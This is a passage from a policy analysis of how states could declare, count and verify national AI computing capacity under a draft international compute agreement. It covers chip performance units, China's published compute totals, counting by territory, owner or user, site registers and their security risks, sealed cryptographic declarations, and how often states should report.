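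An H100-equivalent is more intuitive for most readers, but it has more than one definition. Scher and colleagues define it as 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or a TPP of 15,824. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses dense 8-bit speed instead. A version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rounds the H100 up to 990 trillion operations per second and a TPP of 15,840. That 0.1% difference amounts to 10,000 chips in a total of ten million H100-equivalents.

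All three calculated units depend on specification sheets, which the chipmakers write and sometimes change. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* lists a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second for each Rubin chip, but Nvidia's page now lists 19.2.

The American government has begun to deal with this by requiring tests. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an independent American laboratory must check the specifications of every shipment of certain AI chips to China. The laboratory can test a sample if it chooses the chips itself. The exporter must also explain any changes to the specifications since launch. Two rival states could use the same method if they agreed on a laboratory, though reaching that agreement would probably be harder than testing the chips.

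### Two states, two rankings

Suppose state A has 100,000 A100s and 100,000 Rubins, while state B has 100,000 of Google's seventh-generation TPUs and 400,000 Ascend 910Cs. The table below gives dense speeds from the makers' published figures, with the H100 for comparison.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory (GB) | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
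| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 15,824 | 80 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 624 | 4,992 | 80 | 0.8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 140,000 | 288 | 2.5 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | 36,912 | 192 | 1.1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 1,504 | 12,032 | 128 | 1.5 |

The power figures are rougher than the rest. They include each chip's share of the power used by the system around it, but the Rubin figure is based on a whole data centre and the others on servers or racks. The Ascend figure is an outside estimate.

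With these specifications, the two states' totals would be:

| Unit | State A | State B | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 | 500,000 | B, by 2.5× |
| Megawatts | about 330 | about 690 | B, by 2.1× |
| Peak speed at 16 bits (EFLOPS) | 431 | 532 | B, by 1.2× |
| H100-equivalents from 16-bit speed | 436,000 | 537,000 | B, by 1.2× |
| Peak speed at 8 bits (EFLOPS) | 1,812 | 1,063 | A, by 1.7× |
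| TPP | 14.5 billion | 8.5 billion | A, by 1.7× |
| H100-equivalents from TPP | 916,000 | 537,000 | A, by 1.7× |

State B's total in H100-equivalents is the same by either method, because the TPU and the Ascend, like the H100, are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. State A's total more than doubles under TPP, entirely because of the Rubins. In a negotiation over equal limits, A would want to count 16-bit speed and B would want TPP, and each could cite the same draft treaty in support.

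### Chips built for low precision

A chip that uses numbers with fewer bits can fit more arithmetic into the same silicon and move less data for each calculation. The results are less exact, but AI models tolerate a good deal of rounding. For years the rule of thumb was that halving the number of bits doubled the speed. Under that rule, it makes little difference whether H100-equivalents are calculated from 16-bit or 8-bit speed.

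Nvidia's latest chips break the rule that a chip is four times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips have a particularly large lead over the H100's generation at 4 bits. Blackwell's GB200 version still follows the rule, with 10 petaflops at 4 bits and 2.5 at 16. The later GB300 has 15 petaflops at 4 bits, six times its 16-bit speed. For Rubin, the ratio is almost nine. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell for 4-bit training but only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits.

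The draft agreement defines capacity at 16 bits but calculates training times at 8. It allows for an H100's speed doubling at 8 bits, but a Rubin's speed more than doubles. Three Rubins equal only 12 H100s by 16-bit speed, so they could stay off the register. At 50% utilisation, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 months at 8 bits, or just over seven months at 4 bits.

If the register uses TPP instead, two Rubins are enough to make a covered cluster, because their combined TPP of 280,000 exceeds the limit of 253,184. A single unregistered Rubin would need about 22 months at 4 bits, close to the two years that Scher and colleagues calculated for 16 H100s. Their draft seems to support this reading, since it bases a cluster's capacity on "the sum of per-chip TPP". But it does not specify which bit length to use for a chip that supports several, and it would need the American rule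 of taking the highest value.

TPP gives full credit for 4-bit speed, even though a state may not be able to use that speed for the work an agreement is about. Nvidia lists a 4-bit speed for training, but developers may still do parts of a training run at higher precision, and scientific simulations often need 32 or 64 bits. TPP would then overstate what state A can do. For an agreement meant to prevent dangerous training, overstating is probably better than using the 16-bit figure, which would leave out speed that developers may soon learn to use.

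Counting in TPP still leaves open which processors belong in the total. China's LX2, a general-purpose processor with 304 cores, performs 241.2 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, according to Dongarra (2026). Ten thousand of them would match about 2,400 H100s in 16-bit speed, but a state that counted only GPUs and similar chips would leave them out. The same problem arises in American export rules. *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that a general-purpose processor would need an export licence if it crossed the thresholds written for AI chips. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by counting any chips that someone could configure for AI, if their combined speed is high enough.

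### Memory, bandwidth and networking

None of the units so far measures how much data a chip can hold or how quickly it can read that data. When a model writes an answer, the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, and it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating.

Nvidia's H20 shows that a chip's speed can understate its usefulness. IFP describes it as a downgraded chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export thresholds. It has only 15% of the H100's 16-bit speed, but it came with 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and reads it about 20% faster. A state with 100,000 H20s would declare 15,000 H100-equivalents, but for serving a large model to many users, those chips might be as useful as several times that many H100s.

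The comparison between the invented states changes again under these measures. State B has about 70 petabytes of memory, almost twice state A's 37. Total memory bandwidth is nearly equal, at 2.1 million terabytes per second for A and 2.0 million for B.

Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than speed, but their 1,280-gigabyte limit restricts the size of model an owner could train across small unregistered sites. One way to train over ordinary internet connections is for each site to train a complete copy of the model and exchange updates occasionally, which requires the model to fit in each site's memory. As a rough rule, training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a site with 1,280 gigabytes could train a model of about 80 billion parameters.

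Without the memory test, an owner could keep 106 H20s off the register, because together they are slightly slower than 16 H100s. Those H20s would have over 10,000 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model with more than 600 billion parameters. With the test, the owner could keep only 13 off the register. The test makes no difference for Rubins if the register uses TPP, since two of them already exceed the capacity limit.

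American regulators have also stopped relying on speed alone. Until January 2026, their default was to refuse licences to sell chips like the H200 to China. They now consider applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is a little below both limits. BIS also asks exporters for the chip's memory capacity, its peak power consumption and the speed of its connections to other hardware. A treaty could use the same list in its declaration form.

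Networking is harder to include in a national figure because it depends on the cables and switches installed at each site, so it is better recorded in a cluster register. But a state could add up its memory and memory bandwidth as easily as its TPP. Three totals would be much harder to game than one, because a chip designed to score low on one measure, as the H20 was, would usually score high on another.

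### China's published totals

China's government already announces a national total several times a year. An official of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told a press conference that the country had 2,592 EFLOPS of "intelligent" computing capacity at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier (Zhou and Zhao, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, 2026). The government's target is 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030 (TechNode, *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030*, 2026).

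"Intelligent" computing is the part of the total meant for AI. CSET's translation of MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* distinguishes it from supercomputing. Zhou and Zhao's report doesn't give the numerical precision of the September figure. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, reported 1.88 million petaflops at 16-bit precision, or 1,880 EFLOPS, for the end of March. If the ministry uses the same basis throughout, 2,592 EFLOPS equals 2.6 million H100s. If the figure also includes the doubling from sparsity, it equals only 1.3 million.

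Older figures suggest that the basis for counting has changed at least once. The ministry's figure for intelligent capacity was 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, out of 280 in all (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2025), but 748 EFLOPS in the first quarter of 2025 (Digital China Summit, 2025). The National Data Administration reported 1.59 million petaflops (1,590 EFLOPS) for the end of 2025 (CCPIT, 2026), and the ministry's figure for June 2026 was 2,185 EFLOPS (Yan, 2026).

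| Date | Intelligent capacity (EFLOPS) | Change since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 90 | |
| March 2025 | 748 | +731% in three months |
| September 2025 | 1,054 (implied by the 146% growth rate) | +41% in six months |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | +51% in three months |
| March 2026 | 1,880 | +18% in three months |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | +16% in three months |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | +19% in three months |

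The most likely explanation for the eightfold rise in the first three months of 2025 is that the older figure used 32-bit speed and the newer one 16-bit, since nobody built that much capacity in three months. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits but only 19.5 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so a change of precision could easily account for the jump. The smaller 51% rise at the end of 2025 may be real, or the National Data Administration may count some things that the ministry leaves out.

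Earlier totals also differed. A Chinese report translated by CSET gives 140 EFLOPS for the country's data centres in 2021, and 202 EFLOPS from a count based on the previous six years of server shipments. Those shipments included 19.6 million general-purpose servers and only 500,000 AI servers. An earlier white paper, also translated by CSET, put the total for 2020 at 135 EFLOPS, most of it ordinary computing.

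China's official total and foreign estimates probably don't cover the same chips. The 1,590 EFLOPS that China reported for the end of 2025 would be 1.6 million H100-equivalents, about 11% of the 15 million that Epoch AI estimated for the world at around the same time. Epoch AI counts chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, including some that their owners have not yet installed or have already retired. It leaves out China's smaller chip designers. The Chinese figure presumably covers equipment in operation and may include those designers' chips. The 11% could therefore be too high or too low, and the published figures don't show which. Pilz and colleagues put China's share at 15% in early 2025, but only of the large systems in their incomplete dataset.

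Yan also reports that 71.4% of the country's computing facilities were in use. This is probably the share of capacity that someone had rented or switched on. It can't be the utilisation used to calculate training time, because few real workloads get near 71% of a chip's peak speed.

China could turn its announcements into a usable declaration with little extra work. The ministry would need to state the precision, confirm that the speeds are dense and list the models of chip it includes. Chinese officials might not want to list the models, because the number of Huawei chips would show how well China's factories are doing, and the number of recent Nvidia chips might show how many had been smuggled in.

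### Keeping the conversion table up to date

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also combines amounts of different things into one total. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Some do far more damage per tonne than others, so each has a weight called its ozone-depleting potential, with the refrigerant CFC-11 set at 1. CFC-113, a solvent, has a weight of 0.8, and halon-1301, once common in fire extinguishers, has a weight of 10. A country that used 100 tonnes of CFC-113 and 5 tonnes of halon-1301 would have a weighted total of 80 + 50 = 130 tonnes.

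The parties can change the weights after a scientific review, and if they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can bind everyone. They have been slow to make changes. The treaty still gives halon-1301 its original weight of 10, though later assessments put its effect well above that. Stable but somewhat inaccurate weights have been good enough, partly because countries were phasing the chemicals out anyway.

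AI chips are harder to count in a common unit than ozone-depleting chemicals. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever releases it, but the value of a Rubin compared with an H100 depends on the work it does. New chips also appear every year, whereas the list of ozone-depleting chemicals has changed slowly. The Montreal Protocol's separate limits for CFCs and halons might carry over, though. They prevent a country from making up for using more halons by using fewer CFCs. An agreement on compute could likewise have separate totals for speed and memory instead of combining them in one formula.

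In April 2006, the US Commerce Department replaced its measure of computer performance, Composite Theoretical Performance, with Adjusted Peak Performance. According to BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), officials thought 64-bit speed was the best guide to a computer's value for national security and complained that calculations on short numbers inflated the old measure. Twenty years later, calculations on short numbers matter most for AI, so any unit a treaty adopts may become just as outdated.

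Under the draft agreement, the United States or China could veto a change to the table of conversions between chips, just as either could veto a change to the limits. The director's emergency power does not cover conversions. This could easily lead to deadlock, since almost any change to the table would help one side's total and hurt the other's. The treaty could reduce disputes by fixing the formula and leaving the technical body to apply it. A new chip would enter the table at its highest TPP from the maker's dense specifications, and the technical body would correct the figure once a laboratory had tested the chip.

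If the formula changes, someone has to decide what happens to earlier declarations. Suppose the two invented states had each agreed to a limit of 600,000 H100-equivalents, measured by 16-bit speed, and both were under it. If the technical body then switched to TPP, state A's total would rise from 436,000 to 916,000. State A would be in breach without buying any chips, so the limit would have to change on the same day as the unit.

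When the formula changes, old declarations should probably be recalculated too. Otherwise the change will look like growth, as seems to have happened with China's figures for early 2025. Wealthy countries already revise earlier years of their greenhouse gas inventories when their methods change. Recalculation is possible only if the original data still exist. Anyone could recalculate a state's total if it had declared how many chips of each model it had, but if it had declared only a sum in H100-equivalents, other governments would have to trust it to redo the arithmetic. An agreement could let states keep the counts by model confidential at first, as long as they preserved them for later inspection and kept the original declarations on file with the revised ones.

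## How much geographic detail to give, and how to count secret sites

Once the parties agree on a unit, they have to decide how precisely each will report the location of its capacity. A government could give a single national figure, the address of every cluster, or one of two useful levels of detail in between.

| Level of detail | What other governments can check | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
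| One national figure | Whether the total fits their own estimate | The size and growth of the stock |
| Subtotals by region | Whether each region's figure fits its known sites and electricity supply | Roughly where the capacity is |
| Site list held in confidence | The chips at any site they visit, and whether a site they have found is on the list | Locations and sizes, to the officials who see the list |
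| Public site list | The same, with help from researchers, journalists and employees | Locations and sizes, to everyone |

Regional subtotals help to narrow down a disagreement. Suppose a state declares 5 million H100-equivalents and a rival's analysts estimate 5.6 million. With only a national figure, the missing 600,000 could be anywhere. If the subtotals match the analysts' figures in every province but one, the analysts can focus their satellites on that province and could also check its electricity supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so a province that declares a million of them should have about 1.3 gigawatts available.

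Amazon does not usually disclose how many data centres it has, only that they are in 39 regions, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). Each region has at least three separate zones, all within 100 km of each other. Companies with a similar policy would presumably object less to regional subtotals than to a list of addresses.

Inspectors need the addresses, though, so it is harder to decide who else should see them. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would pass everything it receives, including the cluster registers, to both the United States and China. Each country's register would then be secret from the public but not from its main rival. The parties could instead let only the inspectorate see the registers, but the United States and China might not trust it to catch the other cheating.

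Making the list public would let more people check it for missing sites. A technician at an undeclared cluster, for example, could notice that the cluster isn't listed and report it. But governments and armed groups outside the agreement could also read the list.

A register can also give some locations more precisely than others. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes imaginary "passports" for American warheads, with data fields worked out in consultation with retired defence officials. Its list of locations includes the missile base at Minot, North Dakota, and the assembly plant at Pantex, Texas, but identifies one logistics site only as "South West".

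### Territory, owner and user

A chip's location does not determine which country should count it. Some of the most difficult cases are in Malaysia. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of American export controls, one speaker said that Malaysia was adding three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. The speaker said that some of this capacity belonged to American companies such as Oracle and was probably for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other clients.

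As an example with invented figures, suppose an American company owns 200,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia and rents them all to a Chinese company. Apart from this site, the United States has 5 million, China 2 million and Malaysia 100,000, all owned and used in the country where they are located.

| Rule | United States | China | Malaysia | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 5,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 300,000 | 7,300,000 |
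| Owner | 5,200,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 7,300,000 |
| User | 5,000,000 | 2,200,000 | 100,000 | 7,300,000 |
| Each state uses the rule that adds the site | 5,200,000 | 2,200,000 | 300,000 | 7,700,000 |
| Each state uses the rule that omits the site | 5,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 7,100,000 |

A computing site may be in one state but owned or used from another. Under a cap, each state involved would want to leave the site out of its own total. If a state's future allowance depended on its first declaration, it would want to include the site. The choice between counting by territory, owner or user matters most to small host states. Malaysia's total is three times as high by territory as by owner or user, so a territorial cap could force it to turn away foreign investors.

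Counting by territory remains the easiest to check. Counting by owner uses companies' inventories, but the owner is not always obvious. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* acknowledges that different parties may own the data centre, guard it, own the computing equipment, run its digital security and have access to the computing power.

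Counting by user comes closest to what governments worry about, but users change quickly. A company that rents 20,000 chips from January to March averages about 5,000 over the year, but may have none on 31 December, when the state takes its count. Use should therefore be declared in chip-hours, and this company would declare about 43 million. The treaty would also need to define a user, probably as whoever decides what software runs on the chips. Otherwise, anyone in China who asks an American chatbot a question might count as a Chinese user of American chips.

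### What the American rule on remote access counts

The US government already tries to trace chips to their users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out its November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, if the supplier knows that such companies will use a significant volume of its computing power. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so renting through a Singaporean subsidiary does not avoid the rule. The same applies to companies from other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

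The control also covers chips that are already installed. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre needs a licence if it later takes on enough Chinese customers to cross the threshold, and one that already had such customers has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule depends on the purpose of the computing as well as the user, because it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

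American rules also depend on territory and ownership. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting conditions. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had already confirmed in May that exporters need a licence if the chips' owner is headquartered in China, wherever the chips are.

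Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, shows why regulators might want all three tests. It supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). It has also been suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A territorial count would assign the chips in Malaysia to Malaysia, a count by owner would probably assign them to Singapore, and only a count by user would assign them to China.

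Even this rule has a gap that a national count by user would not have. The threshold of about 758 H100s applies to one data centre or a linked group, so Chinese companies could rent 700 H100s at each of 20 unlinked data centres, or 14,000 in all, without crossing the threshold at any of them.

### Matching the three counts

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule avoided double counting by keeping separate accounts for companies and countries. Once a company had its own authorisation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would stop counting that company's chips against the host country's allocation. The country's account would therefore leave out much of the hardware on its territory. For authorised companies from close allies, BIS would also count computing power by owner and let them place no more than 25% of their total outside allied countries.

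A treaty could instead have each country declare the computing power on its territory and add notes on who owns and uses it, extending the method of the plutonium forms. In the example, Malaysia would declare 300,000 H100-equivalents and note that 200,000 of them were owned by an American company and rented by a Chinese one. The United States would note that it owned 200,000 in Malaysia, and China would note that it rented 200,000 there. If China reported only 50,000, the three governments would know which site to ask about.

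Malaysia would have good reason to keep track of the customers. Baker and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider or host government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation before international inspectors do. If it reports the violation, the customer is probably to blame, but the provider or government may be complicit if it doesn't.

The draft agreement uses different rules for clusters and training runs. Article V makes each state responsible for the clusters within its jurisdiction, which suggests that responsibility depends on where a cluster is located. Article IV covers runs by the state "or any entity within its jurisdiction", which might include a Chinese company's run in Malaysia. Both countries might then report it. This would do little harm because the technical body could see that the two notices described the same run. Counting the same chips twice, however, would inflate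 a total.

Countries outside the agreement are a more serious problem. If a Chinese company rents chips in a country that has not joined, no host government declares them. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative states. The draft agreement similarly includes a presumption against selling AI chips to non-members. Companies from those countries could still rent chips in member states, where the technical body would monitor them.

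### Would a site list be a target list?

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed targeting Amazon's cloud, and that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the company's UAE region. According to the Uptime Institute, this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

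A month later, a senior officer in Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. The Next Web (2026) describes a video that began with a blurred satellite view of the site and then switched to sharp night-vision footage. The caption read, "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." Iran did not carry out the threat, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

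Iran did not need a treaty register to find any of these places. Large data centres are hard to hide, as an IT professor told Chan, and their fences, guards and cameras protect against intruders, not missiles. Much of what a register would contain is already public. For example, Help Net Security gives estimates of about 471,000 high-end processors and 751 megawatts for Amazon's Project Rainier site in New Carlisle, Indiana.

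A complete register would still help an attacker. It would include medium-sized sites that outsiders have not found and distinguish a building full of new AI chips from an ordinary cloud data centre next door. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, compares data centres to the aircraft, airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. It also considers cyberattacks, interference with supply chains, and propaganda that stirs up local opposition to data centres and the power and water projects that serve them. A public list would also make such campaigns easier.

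Baker and colleagues respond to the fear that disclosed sites could be attacked by noting that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their nuclear bases. They add that deterrence and shielding could reduce the risk.

This argument is fairly good for the United States and China, since each could retaliate and each probably knows where the other's largest sites are. The comparison is less reassuring about what would happen after an attack. The superpowers did not have to share the positions of their missile submarines at sea, so losing every base on the list would not have disarmed either of them. Data centres can't move, and although a developer can keep spare copies of a model elsewhere, it needs chips to run them.

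The argument is even weaker for the Gulf states. Deterrence between two nuclear powers does not protect a data centre in Abu Dhabi from Iran, which was already under American and Israeli attack when it struck Amazon's sites. Gulf hosts would therefore have much more to fear from a leak.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the threat of an attack on data centres gives states leverage to demand inspections and other transparency from their rivals. It recommends building data centres in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. Scher and colleagues decided against requiring this, partly because many data centres are already near cities and could probably be shut down without much collateral damage. However, leaders who expect a rival to attack the sites on a register have a reason to keep some of their chips off it.

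### What START I kept confidential

The nuclear exchange that Baker and colleagues cite was only partly public. Under START I, the arms reduction treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, the parties could publish much of the main data, which listed the weapons at each named base. A classified agreement covered exact coordinates and site diagrams, which went only to the other government. Each diagram marked the boundaries of the area open to inspection, so both sides knew beforehand where inspectors could go.

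A compute agreement could divide its information in the same way. Each government might publish a national total and confidentially give the other the coordinates and diagrams of its clusters. A diagram would have to show which buildings contained AI chips, but it could leave out the cooling plant and electrical equipment, because those details would help a saboteur and aren't needed to count chips.

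Information shared under START I was easier to keep confidential because the treaty began with only two parties. If 50 states joined a compute agreement and all of them received every diagram, the diagrams would be only as secure as the most careless state kept them. The risk of a leak would be lower if each state's diagrams went only to the inspectorate, the United States and China, but the other 48 states would have to accept that the two powers knew more about them than the 48 knew about one another.

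### The subtraction problem

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have clusters whose existence they may want to conceal. Even a single national figure can expose them. Suppose a state truthfully declares 5 million H100-equivalents, of which 4.6 million are civilian and 400,000 are in secret military clusters. Other governments can estimate the civilian part from satellite images, company reports and permits, and then subtract:

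secret capacity = declared total − civilian capacity

How much they learn depends on the error in their estimate. If the estimate is centred on the true figure, the results are:

| Error in the civilian estimate | Implied secret capacity |
|---|---|
| ±1% (46,000) | 354,000 to 446,000 |
| ±5% (230,000) | 170,000 to 630,000 |
| ±10% (460,000) | 0 to 860,000 |

The other governments can't tell whether there is any secret capacity if the error is 10%, but they know roughly how much there is if the error is 1%.

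Repeated declarations reveal more than a single one. Suppose a year later civilian capacity has grown to 5.2 million and secret capacity to 800,000, so the state declares 6 million. If the other governments underestimate civilian capacity by 5% both times, they will calculate 630,000 secret H100-equivalents in the first year and 1,060,000 in the second. Both figures are too high by more than 200,000, but the calculated growth of 430,000 is close to the true 400,000 because most of the error cancels. A rival could learn that a military programme had roughly doubled without knowing its exact size.

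Regional subtotals make the problem worse. If all 400,000 secret chips are in a province with only 20,000 civilian ones, the province's subtotal is 420,000. A 10% error in the civilian estimate is now only 2,000 chips, so the rival learns the size of the secret programme to within 1%, and roughly where it is. Larger regions, each with plenty of civilian capacity, would hide it better. A full register of civilian clusters would help the rival about as much as a precise estimate, because subtracting the registered chips from the subtotal would leave only the secret clusters and those too small to register.

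A dishonest state avoids this by leaving its secret chips out of the declaration. It declares only its 4.6 million civilian chips, which matches a precise estimate of its civilian sites. Subtracting that estimate from the declared total therefore exposes secret chips only if the state included them.

To catch the omission, other governments need an estimate of all the state's chips, for example from production and sales records. If that estimate is 5 million with an error of 1%, a declaration of 4.6 million is clearly false. If the error is 10%, the true figure could be anywhere from 4.5 to 5.5 million, and other governments can't tell that the declaration is false. That uncertainty protects an honest state's secret programme, but it also hides a cheating state's missing chips. The 400,000 chips missing here could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, more than twice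 the 5 × 10²⁶ used in the largest runs mentioned earlier.

Rivals may know more about how much secret compute a state has than about where it is. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government programmes obtained most of their chips through suppliers that investigators could trace. If a rival can already make a rough estimate from sales, a state reveals little by including these chips in its national total, but listing the sites could reveal locations the rival did not know about.

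### Bands and exemptions

Including secret clusters in the declared total, as the UK does with plutonium outside safeguards, is the simplest choice and suits a cap on capacity. A state could further hide their capacity by declaring a wide range for the total, such as 4.5 to 5.5 million. Even a rival that knew the civilian capacity was exactly 4.6 million could then conclude only that the secret capacity was between zero and 900,000.

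With a band, however, a state with no secret compute could add 900,000 chips without changing its declaration. The parties could reduce this advantage by counting every state at the top of its band when they apply a cap. A band also hides less about secret compute when a state moves out of it. If a state has 5 million civilian chips when it first declares more than 5.5 million in total, a rival can work out that about 500,000 are secret.

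An exemption would remove secret clusters from the total. Each state could keep a fixed amount of compute undeclared, and the others would assume that it used the full amount. Subtracting the listed sites from the declared total would then reveal nothing about the secret ones. But the exemption would have to be small, since about 8,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a year, and armed forces might well want more than that. Under the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, almost any exemption large enough to be useful would be too large.

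A state could also claim the same exemption for several sites. Suppose it may keep 8,000 H100s undeclared but has five secret sites with 8,000 each. When inspectors find one, the government says it is the exempt site, so inspectors have to find a second to prove a violation. If the government had to choose the exempt site in advance, the first site found would have a four-in-five chance of being illegal, assuming inspectors were equally likely to find any of the five.

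### Sealed declarations

A government can choose in advance without disclosing the choice if it files a cryptographic commitment. It writes a record with the location of the site and the number of chips, adds a long random number, and puts both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a short string of characters:

seal = hash(record + random number)

Other governments receive only the seal and can't work out the record from it. If inspectors later visit the site, the declaring government gives them the record and the random number, and they repeat the calculation. If the result matches the seal, this shows that the government has not changed the record since it filed the seal, because finding another record with the same seal is practically impossible.

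The random number is essential because, without it, there are few enough possible records to try them all. A country of 9.6 million square kilometres contains 960 million 100-metre squares. If the number of chips can take any of 1,000 values, there are about 10¹² combinations. A computer that tried ten billion a second would find the right one in under two minutes. A 256-bit random number makes this search infeasible.

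If a rival finds a suspicious building and asks about it, an honest government can open the seal for that location and show that it declared the site months earlier. A government that left the site out has no seal to open and can't backdate one. The rival learns nothing about sites it has not found. To also hide the number of secret sites, every state could file 100 seals, most of them for blank records.

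A dishonest government might try to insure itself by sealing false records for places where it was thinking of hiding chips. The agreement can make this costly by counting the chips in every record towards the state's cap or exemption. Some kinds of commitment allow others to check the sum without opening the records. One common kind has the form:

seal = gˣ × hʳ

Here x is the number of chips, r is the random number, and g and h are fixed public values in a suitable mathematical system. Multiplying two seals adds the exponents, so seals for 30,000 and 50,000 chips combine into a seal for 80,000. The government can then use a further proof to show that the total is below the cap without disclosing the total.

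This would largely solve the subtraction problem for an agreement that only caps capacity. Other governments would learn that the state had no more than, say, 6 million H100-equivalents in its sealed records, but not whether it had 5 million or 5.9 million. They would get much less reassurance about how fast the total was growing.

A cryptographically sealed record can still be false. A government could record 8,000 chips at a site that has 80,000, or leave the site out. Inspectors could unseal some records at random to check the counts, but each unsealed record would reveal a secret site. The government would also have to trust that nobody would break the cryptography while the locations still needed to be secret.

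### Limited access for inspectors

Article VII(5) of the draft agreement lets the technical body choose different monitoring methods for different clusters, depending on how likely their owners are to use them for AI and how sensitive they are for national security. At a sensitive facility, foreign inspectors might have less physical access and face stricter security during visits, while automated equipment might do more of the checking.

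Scher and colleagues recognise that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that some of their clusters above the 16-chip threshold may have nothing to do with AI. They still want evidence that nobody is using these clusters for dangerous AI work, and warn that other states might think it unfair to treat them differently. A government that wanted to break the rules would have an obvious reason to do so at a site it had described as sensitive.

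Article VII(5) could protect the work done at a secret military cluster but not the secrecy of its location, because Article V has no exemption for secret sites. A state would still have to register the cluster's location, chips and connections, and the technical body would send the entry to Washington and Beijing.

A sealed entry could keep a site's location secret until a rival found it, and Article VII(5) could then limit what inspectors saw inside. If the agreement only capped capacity, inspectors would only need to count the chips. If it banned large training runs, they would also need a way to check what the chips had been doing, which an intelligence agency would probably resist more than the count.

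## How often to report

A state has probably installed more chips by the time other governments read its declared total. Reporting more often keeps the declared figures closer to the actual total, but it also makes more work for chip owners and gives rivals more figures from which to estimate secret capacity.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses different intervals for different kinds of information.

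| What states report | When |
|---|---|
| High-consequence AI systems, their hardware and data centres (an early stage, before binding limits) | Once a year |
| First cluster register | Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect |
| Updates to the register | At least every 90 days |
| Transfers of AI chips | At least 14 days beforehand |
| Training runs above 10²² FLOP | Before the run starts |

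The 90-day interval is close to the quarterly one in the American rule proposed in 2024. The chemical and plutonium declarations are annual.

### How quickly a total goes out of date

The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6× in a year, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a state's capacity grows at the same rate, after t years it is:

capacity = declared total × 2.6ᵗ

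For a state that declares 5 million H100-equivalents, the gap just before the next report would be:

| Reporting interval | Actual capacity | Missing from the last report | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 13.0 million | 8.0 million | 62% |
| Six months | 8.1 million | 3.1 million | 38% |
| Three months | 6.3 million | 1.3 million | 21% |

These figures assume that the report arrives on the day of the count. If states had 90 days to file an annual report, as they do for chemicals, the newest available figure could be 15 months old. By then, the state in the example would have 16.5 million H100-equivalents.

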